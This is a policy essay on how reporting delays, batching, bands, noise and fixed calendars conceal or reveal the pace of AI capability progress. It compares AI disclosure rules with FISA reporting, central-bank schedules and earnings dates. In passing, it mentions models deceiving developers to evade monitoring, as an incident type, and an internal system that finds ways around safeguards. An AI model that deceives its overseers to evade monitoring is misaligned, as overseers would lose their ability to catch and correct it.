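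Acceleration takes longer to establish. A developer that reports one threshold in the first year and two in the second has not necessarily doubled its speed. It could have covered nearly 20 units and then little more than 10, or 10 and then nearly 30, so its second-year speed could be anything from half to three times its first-year speed. Suppose instead that a developer moves at 1 unit a month for three years and 2 units a month for the next three. It reports three further thresholds by month 36 and a total of six by month 48, so it covered fewer than 40 units in the first three years and more than 20 in the fourth. An observer can then be certain that the developer sped up, but this is a year after it did, and the ratio of the two speeds could still be anything from 1.5 to 4. By month 72, when the total is ten, the range has narrowed to between 1.5 and 2.7.

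### Fewer thresholds, pooled reports and confidential readers

Setting thresholds further apart has a stronger effect than reporting less often. If the thresholds in the running example were 30 units apart instead of 10, the report at month 24 would show only that the average speed was between 1.25 and 2.5 units a month. But a developer could then move 29 units closer to a dangerous level without having anything to report.

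Several developers could also publish one pooled report that gives only their total number of crossings. In the running example, one developer crosses its later thresholds at months 10, 16 and 20, and the other at months 4, 10 and 20. Their pooled half-yearly reports would show 1, 2, 1 and 2 new crossings, or three each year. The public could work out the pair's average pace but couldn't see that one developer was speeding up and the other slowing down.

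Pooling does much less to hide each developer's pace from its rivals. In a pool of two, each developer can subtract its own crossings from the total to get the other's. In a pool of five, each learns only the combined pace of the other four, which gives some protection unless one company accounts for most of the crossings. The public can learn from pooled announcements how fast the industry is moving, but not which company needs watching.

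A third option is to give the full details to one reader in confidence. This hides the speed of progress only if the reader's published verdict doesn't reveal it. METR's main published conclusion about Anthropic was a ratio of speeds, so the redactions hid only the reasons for it.

The terms of confidential access vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on Anthropic's internal report, whereas METR had wider access for its assessment of acceleration. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed some wording and improved one of their methods after its comments. A veto can also reveal information, because readers who know that a review is under way will suspect a bad verdict if it never appears.

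### Adding noise

A developer could also date its reports accurately but add small random errors to the numbers in them. Differential privacy is a precise theory of how much such noise conceals. Computer scientists developed it so that a hospital, for example, could publish statistics without exposing any one patient's information.

Consider two histories that are identical except for one event, such as a crossing in March that happens in history A but not in history B. A randomized reporting rule is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible reports,

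P(reports in S, given A) ≤ e^ε × P(reports in S, given B)

and the same holds with A and B exchanged. The reports can then change an observer's odds on the March crossing by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 0.5, that factor is 1.65, so someone who started at 50% can't end above 62%.

For a single count, a rule can satisfy this by adding a random number drawn from a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of √2/ε. Repeated reports are harder to protect because an observer can combine them, so the protection has to cover the series as a whole. In 2010 Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues extended the theory to this case, which they called continual observation.

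The simplest method adds fresh noise to the count of new events in each report. Each event appears in only one count, so the guarantee holds for the whole series. An observer can add up the counts to get a running total, which has an error of √(2n)/ε after n reports. Another method publishes noisy totals for blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more periods, so that any running total is the sum of a few blocks. Its error grows only with a power of the logarithm of n, but it takes hundreds of reports to become more accurate than the simplest method.

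If events keep happening at a steady rate, the error under either method grows more slowly than the total, so protecting single events doesn't hide the overall rate. Suppose a developer counts small milestones, such as newly passed tests, and passes 30 a month. With ε at 0.5, each monthly count has an error of about 2.8. After two years the total is 720, with an error of about 14, or 2%. Readers can't tell whether the developer passed a particular test in March, but if its pace doubles to 60 a month, they can see the change in the next report.

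To hide the doubling, the rule would have to protect many events at once. When two histories differ in k events, the odds can shift by a factor of e^(kε), compared with e^ε for a single event. A year at 60 a month differs from a year at 30 a month by 360 events, so the developer would need 360 times as much noise. That would produce an error of about 1,000 on a monthly count of 30 or 60, making the reports useless for any other purpose.

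Capability thresholds are crossed so rarely that the noise obscures them even in the first report. If the developer in the running example added this noise to its half-yearly count of new thresholds, nearly four in ten reports for periods with no crossing would show at least one after rounding. At 1.5 units a month, the error in the average speed would take almost 500 years of reports to fall to 10%. So noise can hide the pace of rare events in practice, but only by making every report unreliable about whether a dangerous crossing has happened. That rules it out for safety announcements, though it might suit frequent measurements such as test scores.

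### California's law

The California Legislature's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (*SB 53*, 2025) requires developers to give different information to the state and to the public. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. If a developer keeps to the default schedule and its summaries mention thresholds, the office could date a change in risk to within a quarter.

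The law requires a large developer to publish summaries of a model's risk assessments and their results before or when it releases the model. The developer must also publish any material change to its safety framework within 30 days, with a justification, so outsiders soon learn if it has redefined a threshold. It does not have to announce the date on which it crossed a threshold.

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe each redaction and keep the redacted information for five years. An investigator could later use those records to help reconstruct the dates. From January 2027, the office will also publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, but not on capabilities. The report will pool the incidents without naming developers, though readers may be able to guess who was involved because few companies are large enough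 to have much to contribute.

### The European code

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires developers of general-purpose AI who sign it to submit a Model Report to the EU's AI Office by the time they put a model on the market. If the model is among the developer's most capable on the market, the developer must update the report at least every six months. The AI Office receives each update within five business days of its final approval, unredacted unless national security laws require otherwise.

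A half-yearly report would normally date each crossing only to within six months, but these reports also outline how the developer intends to develop the model over the next six months and how its future models may differ in capability. They cover developments, such as scaling laws, that suggest new ways to improve models. The AI Office could compare what the developer expected in one report with what it had achieved by the next, which is better evidence of acceleration than a pair of crossing dates.

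The public sees much less. Developers publish a summary only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The code also exempts models that are as safe as one the developer has already assessed. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk hosted by the research organization FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that releases three sizes of model together and does most of the work on the largest.

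According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission's powers to request information and recall models took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties did. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's policy comes closest to a public calendar. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, with a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. If a model crossed a threshold the day after one coverage date, the first report to cover it could be almost seven months away.

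Two rules shorten that wait. One is Anthropic's promise to report on a significantly riskier internal model within 30 days of identifying it. The other requires a separate analysis when Anthropic releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. Both rules depend on Anthropic's own judgment, so it still has some control over the date.

Each Risk Report also reviews decisions made since the previous report to use risky new models internally. If the report dates those decisions, readers can recover some of the information that batching would otherwise hide.

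The policy also requires an external reviewer to examine a report if it is significantly redacted and covers a model that Anthropic believes has crossed its threshold for automated research. If Anthropic commissioned reviews only when this rule applied, announcing one would reveal that a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic avoids this by commissioning reviews at other times too, as it did for its August report.

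### Access before release in the United States

The US government has sought access to models more than it has sought regular reports. In August 2024, its AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their major new models before and after release. This access follows the launch schedule, so a government that relies on it may learn little about models that companies keep for internal use.

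Suppose a government receives every model exactly 30 days before release. It learns the model's capabilities a month before the public does. If the 30-day rule is public, everyone else can conclude on launch day that the model existed at least 30 days earlier, which makes the latest possible date for its threshold crossings a month earlier too.

Evaluators who work inside a company don't depend on launches or announcement dates, because someone with an employee's access can see test results as they arrive. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators.

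| Source of information | When it arrives | Who reads it | What it shows about timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | State office only | Changes in risk, at best to the quarter |
| California, transparency reports | At or before release | Public | Latest possible date for a released model's crossings |
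| EU Model Reports | At release, then at least every six months for the most capable models | AI Office, with public summaries in some cases | Half-year windows, plus plans for the next six months |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Every three to six months | Public, with a fuller version for reviewers | Position on the coverage date |
| US access before release | Before launch | Government testers | That the model existed when testing began |

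### News that won't wait for the calendar

Calendars hide less than the calculations suggest, mainly because of product launches. Suppose the developer in the running example reports every six months but also releases a model one month after each crossing, with the risk summary that California requires. The public then learns of the crossings at months 11, 17 and 21. The last two intervals are six and four months, the same as before the developer adopted a calendar.

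A developer could hold its releases until the next reporting date, but it would lose sales. If it stops releasing models, reports tied to launches stop too, even if research continues. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. During such a pause, the public has to rely on scheduled reports and on Anthropic's rule for risky internal models.

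Incident reports are also due outside the regular schedule. California gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Such a report would give the state dated evidence about a capability long before the next quarterly summary. Under the EU code, the deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report has to identify the model and give the start and end dates of the incident. Developers can still batch some incidents, though, by adding similar ones to the report on the first if they occur before it is due.

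Companies that sell shares face additional deadlines. Between two Risk Reports, Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) and its amendments disclosed the finding about a doubled pace. Observers who rely on the press can still get the date wrong. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy, appeared on November 19, nine days after the amendment that announced the finding.

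Outside reviews add information about past capabilities at unscheduled times. METR's two reviews of the August report appeared 67 and 83 days after it. In the second, METR questioned whether Anthropic's models had been below the threshold on July 15.

### Coverage dates as timestamps

When a report gives a coverage date, observers know exactly which day it describes. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* compares scores from the August report on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Because the August report covered models as of July 15, observers could infer that Model 2 existed by then, a month before they heard of it. Without the coverage date, they could have said only that it existed by August 14.

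Anthropic may include information from after that date in a report but doesn't promise that it will be complete. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, points out that the July 15 date fell before the release of Claude Opus 5. Similarly, the February report's claims covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and so did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anyone who read either report as describing Anthropic on the day of publication could have missed a more capable model.

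Mowshowitz remarks that a one-month lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. A regulator could shorten the permitted lag as progress speeds up, but everyone could then infer from the change that progress had sped up, unless the regulator had set the schedule of reductions in advance.

### When the date itself moves

The timing of a report is evidence only when the developer can choose the date. Anthropic's window for its next Risk Report runs from mid-November to mid-February, about 90 days, so the choice of day could convey up to 6.5 bits of information.

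Suppose observers think there is a 30% chance that a developer has crossed an important threshold since its last report, and that it publishes early 60% of the time when it has crossed one and 20% of the time when it hasn't. If the report comes early, their estimate should rise to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.14), or 56%, before they read it. A late report can be just as informative if a company usually needs extra time to handle bad news.

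A missing report can be informative too. Under the EU code, a developer can skip its six-monthly update if it will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month, if the current model hasn't changed, or if the current model counts as similarly safe or safer. If an expected update doesn't arrive and the AI Office can rule out the last two reasons, it can infer that a launch is close. Outsiders might draw the same conclusion when a public summary they expected doesn't appear.

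In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed its latest evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It said the extra time had let its staff improve their methods for drawing out a model's full abilities, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. The explanation is plausible, and a three-day overrun is weak evidence of anything. But the longer interval also doubled the possible gap between tests, which could double the uncertainty about when a model crossed a threshold.

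Published targets can reveal speed even when a company beats them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of building, by January 1, 2027, an internal system that finds ways around the company's safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programs. Anthropic finished on October 6, 2026, 87 days early, and reported it on October 19. This was a safety goal, but a capability target would work the same way. Observers would learn how fast the developer had moved compared with its own forecast, even if they knew nothing about the distance between thresholds.

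## How reporting rules in other fields blur timing

The arguments so far for and against delays, batches and fixed dates rest mostly on calculation, but three older practices show how such rules work in real organizations. US technology companies report the number of secret government orders for customer data as a wide range. Central banks announce interest rates on dates they publish in advance. Publicly traded companies choose which day to report their earnings, within a legal deadline.

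### Secret orders in wide bands

The US government can make communications companies hand over data for national security investigations. The FBI issues national security letters, which cover records such as billing details but not the content of messages. Orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) can also cover content. Companies generally have to keep both kinds of demand secret, and until 2014 the government classified even the total number of demands.

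After Edward Snowden leaked classified documents in 2013, companies asked to publish how many national security requests they received. The U.S. Department of Justice (2014) set the terms in a letter to Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and Yahoo, and extended them to similar companies in a notice to the surveillance court the same day. Every six months, a company could report its national security letters, its FISA orders for content and its other FISA orders separately, in bands of 1,000 starting with 0–999, or report one combined total in bands of 250. Companies had to wait six months after the end of a reporting period to publish the separate FISA figures, so an order was six to twelve months old when it was first counted in a public report.

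A service's first FISA order had a longer wait of two years if the government decided that disclosing it would reveal a new target of surveillance. Such an order received in the second half of 2014 would first count in a report of January 1, 2017. An update to an existing service didn't start a new wait if the company had already disclosed orders of the same type for that service. Any company could also add a note that its figures might or might not include delayed orders, so readers could learn nothing about a company from its note.

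Of all these terms, the two-year wait comes closest to a delay rule for AI thresholds, because both conceal that something has happened for the first time. A developer could also copy the note by stating in every report that it might omit crossings from the past two years. But the developer could then no longer use its reports to assure readers that a model was still below a threshold.

The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 put the bands into law and added narrower ones. A company can now report half-yearly by type of order in bands of 1,000 or 500, half-yearly as a total in bands of 250, or annually as a total in bands of 100. Every scale starts at zero, so a company that has received FISA orders but no national security letters can't say that it received no letters. If it reports in bands of 500, it can say only that it received between 0 and 499. A clause reproduced in FindLaw's *Public reporting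 by persons subject to orders* also lets the government and a company agree on a different form or schedule.

Unlike capped delays and fixed dates, bands can hide a long-run rate. A company that receives 10 orders every half-year and one that receives 240 will both report 0–249 each time. After ten reports, readers know only that the total lies between 0 and 2,490, so they can estimate the average no better than after the first. The bands hide the rate because they apply to each period's new orders. If companies reported a running total in bands of 250, ten reports would narrow the average to a range of about 25 orders per half-year.

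Bands hide less about growth when the numbers are large. If a company's orders rise from 5,100 to 10,200, it will report 5,000–5,999 and then 10,000–10,999, and readers can work out that the number grew by a factor of between 1.7 and 2.2. A developer crosses so few capability thresholds that all its reports would fall in the lowest band, even if that band were only "0 to 3". That would hide both how fast the developer was progressing and whether it had crossed a dangerous threshold at all. Bands are better suited to frequent events, such as attempts to misuse a model.

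### The dispute over Twitter's numbers

Twitter wanted to be more precise, and in April 2014 it sent the FBI a draft report on the second half of 2013. It wanted to publish exact totals, including zero, or ranges such as 1–99 for each type of order and 1–24 for all types combined. Because these ranges started at 1, they would have shown whether the company had received any orders. Twitter (2016) said in its complaint that it did not seek to disclose details of any specific order. The FBI refused in September but was willing to let Twitter say that the orders affected only an "infinitesimally small percentage" of its users. Twitter sued the following month.

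The government argued mainly that a series of precise figures would help adversaries. *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (Bress and VanDyke, 2023) cites a declaration by Jay Tabb, a senior FBI official, which warned that the figures would show "incremental increases or decreases in collection over time". Adversaries could use them to tell whether investigators were focusing on Twitter, and whether and when the company had received a particular kind of order. Other companies would then ask to publish the same details, and adversaries could compare the reports to see which services were safe to use.

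Twitter replied that the government had no specific evidence that the totals would do harm. It also argued that the wide ranges misled users about how little surveillance there was, which could discourage them from speaking freely, and kept the public from holding officials to account. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Sessions* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found the government's explanation too general to justify the restriction. The government then submitted more detailed classified declarations. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Barr* (2020), the same court accepted that publishing totals alone could cause grave harm "even years after the relevant time period".

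The appeals court upheld that ruling in March 2023, when Twitter's figures were more than nine years old. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Opinion (March 6, 2023)* (2023).

These rulings settled whether the restrictions were lawful. They don't show that the bands ever kept an adversary from learning anything. The appeals court relied mainly on classified evidence that Twitter's lawyers never saw, although VanDyke thought the public declaration was enough. An outsider would need the secret counts to measure how well the bands work.

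The government's position suggests that delay protects a single event better than it protects a pattern. Two years was long enough to conceal a first order, but the government objected to publishing precise totals even after several years. Similarly, an AI developer might be willing to reveal an old crossing date but not a complete series of dates that could show rivals how its research responds to more staff or computing power.

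The reporting bands in the 2015 law can fail to hide when a company receives its first order. Twitter showed the district court reports in which Adobe, Cisco, Automattic, Wickr and Nest stated that they had received no national security requests in at least one period. The court accepted that the reports existed without deciding whether they were true. The bands apply to companies already under a duty of secrecy, so a company that has received no orders can apparently say so. If it reports zero for three years and then switches to "0–249", the change suggests that it has received its first order, even though the band includes zero.

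The same thing could happen with AI thresholds. If a developer regularly states that its models are below a threshold and then adopts vaguer wording, readers will suspect that a model has crossed it. To avoid this, the developer would have to use vague wording from the start, before it had anything to conceal.

### Interest rates on a calendar

Central banks moved to fixed dates because they wanted markets to understand them better. Until November 2000, the Bank of Canada could change its main interest rate at 9 a.m. on any business day. When traders thought a change was likely, many waited until after nine to trade. With so few people trading, prices became less reliable.

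The timing of the Bank of Canada's rate changes also gave a misleading impression of its motives. Between early 1996 and October 2000, the US Federal Reserve changed its rate ten times, and the Bank of Canada followed the next day on seven of those occasions. Many people concluded that it was simply copying the Fed, although it had made 25 changes in all.

Under the new rule, the Bank of Canada would have eight announcement dates a year, five to eight weeks apart (Bank of Canada, *A New System of Fixed Dates for Announcing Changes*, 2000). It would issue a statement on each date whether or not it changed the rate, and would act between dates only in extraordinary circumstances. The first date was December 5, 2000 (Investment Executive, *Bank of Canada releases schedule for interest rate announcements*, 2000).

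Aba (2001), in *Don't Mess with Mr. In-Between*, measured the early effects using the interest rate on 30-day loans to companies with good credit. Volatility, the standard deviation of daily rates within a month, averaged 0.06 percentage points in Canada both before the change and in the ten months after it. In the United States, it rose from 0.05 to 0.12 over the same periods. Aba then used US volatility and movements in the Bank's own rate to predict what Canadian volatility would have been under the old system. Actual volatility was lower than predicted in nine of the ten months.

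This evidence is encouraging but limited. Three of Aba's five statistical models, including both models of treasury bills, showed no significant break after the Bank adopted fixed dates. Ten months is also a short period, and Aba acknowledged that Canada might have had fewer domestic economic shocks.

Parent, Munro and Parker, three Bank employees, reviewed longer-term evidence in *An Evaluation of Fixed Announcement Dates* (2003). Before the change, only US economic data had a significant effect on Canadian short-term interest rates. Afterwards, Canadian employment and retail sales figures significantly affected three-month interest rate futures and US data no longer did, although US industrial production still affected two-year rates. Changes in the Bank's rate also stopped having a significant effect on market rates, which suggests that traders had become better at predicting them. But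 the Canadian and US economies diverged at about the same time, and Parent and colleagues accept that this could explain some of the new attention to Canadian data.

Fixed dates removed uncertainty about when the Bank would act, but not about what it would do. In September 2002, it surprised many observers by leaving its rate unchanged on a scheduled date.

The calendar also made unscheduled moves more informative. When the Bank could act on any day, people could infer little from its choice of day about how worried it was. After it promised to depart from its schedule only in extraordinary circumstances, an unscheduled move was a sign that it thought circumstances were extraordinary. It made an unscheduled cut of half a percentage point after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

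The Fed had a schedule too, but it made surprise rate cuts in January and April 2001, and Aba attributes much of the rise in US volatility to them. Canadian volatility jumped after the January cut but not after the April one. Aba suggests that traders had learned in January that the Bank of Canada would keep to its own dates. If so, traders believed the Bank's published schedule only after seeing the Bank keep to it when it had a reason not to.

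Anthropic's promise to report on a much riskier internal model within 30 days works like the Bank's exception for extraordinary circumstances. It gets urgent news out sooner, but an unscheduled report would reveal that Anthropic had found something important.

In other respects, interest rates are a poor guide to AI thresholds. A central bank can make its decision just before the announcement date, so it isn't holding back an old decision. The Bank also estimated that a change in its rate takes 18 to 24 months to have its full effect on inflation, so a wait of up to eight weeks matters fairly little. AI models cross capability thresholds whether or not a report is due, and the next crossing may follow within months.

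Relying on official statements may also have a drawback. *News releases and volatility*, a later Bank of Canada note, describes a trade-off in which more signaling by a central bank can calm markets but make prices less responsive to new economic data. Observers who came to depend on AI developers' scheduled reports might likewise pay less attention to independent tests.

### Early and late earnings reports

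Publicly traded US companies have to file their quarterly accounts within 40 or 45 days of the end of the quarter, depending on their size. Within that limit, they choose when to announce their earnings. Most keep to a similar timetable each year, so investors can tell when a report is early or late.

Chambers and Penman (1984), in *Timeliness of Reporting and the Stock Price Reaction to Earnings Announcements*, compared the dates when companies reported earnings with the dates their past habits would predict. Early reports tended to contain good news and late ones bad news, and investors treated a missed date as a warning. Bagnoli, Kross and Watts (2002), in a paper subtitled *A Day Late, a Penny Short*, instead used dates that managers had given in advance. They found that each day of delay was associated with earnings about one cent a share lower.

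The date a company schedules for its earnings report can also hint at the results. *Time Will Tell* (Johnson and So, 2018) found that companies that scheduled their announcements later than expected went on to report worse news than those that scheduled them earlier. Investors could see the chosen dates weeks in advance, but share prices didn't reflect the information until the earnings came out. Investors may notice a missed date more easily than one scheduled slightly late.

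None of this proves that managers postpone bad news on purpose. Losses can take longer to calculate and audit than profits. Anthropic also gave an innocent explanation for its three-day overrun in 2024. Investors can profit from the pattern without knowing its cause, but a regulator would need to know the cause to decide whether to punish a late report.

The earnings results would be hard to apply directly to AI. Investors can compare a company's latest reporting date with years of earlier quarterly reports, but AI developers have published too few regular reports to establish a usual schedule. Investors and regulators may also react to a threshold crossing in opposite ways, so it is unclear what counts as good news.

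Late earnings reports do little to distort estimates of growth, however, because the accounts always cover a fixed quarter. If a company reports its spring results three weeks late, investors still know that it earned the money between April and June. A coverage date likewise identifies the period that an AI report describes. If a regulator fixed the coverage dates and gave developers some choice about when to publish, the public would get the information later, but observers could still measure speed over the same periods.

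### Commitment, enforcement and side channels

| | National security orders | Interest rates | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Congress set the options, but the government and a company can agree on others | The central bank binds itself, with an exception for extraordinary circumstances | The law sets a deadline, and the company picks the day |
| Enforcement | Legal penalties for disclosing classified information | Loss of credibility if the bank departs from its schedule | Regulatory penalties for missing the deadline, and investors' reactions to a late date |
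| Side channels | Reports of zero from companies with no orders | Unscheduled moves and officials' public comments | The date a company schedules or misses |

AI developers' voluntary policies most resemble the central bank's commitment, since the main penalty for breaking them is a loss of trust. Anyone can check whether a central bank issued its statement on the promised day or a developer published its report on time, but only an auditor could confirm that the developer's report included every threshold crossing. Legal penalties don't remove the need for an auditor, because a regulator has to discover an omission before punishing it.

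A fixed calendar doesn't stop officials from revealing information at other times, so the Bank of Canada also restricts what they say in public. Under its *"Blackout" guidelines for communications around fixed announcement dates*, members of its Governing Council give no speeches or interviews about the economic outlook or interest rates around each announcement. An AI developer could impose a similar silence on its executives before a report, but it would be harder to maintain because executives have to talk to investors and customers, and anyone who uses a newly released model can test it.
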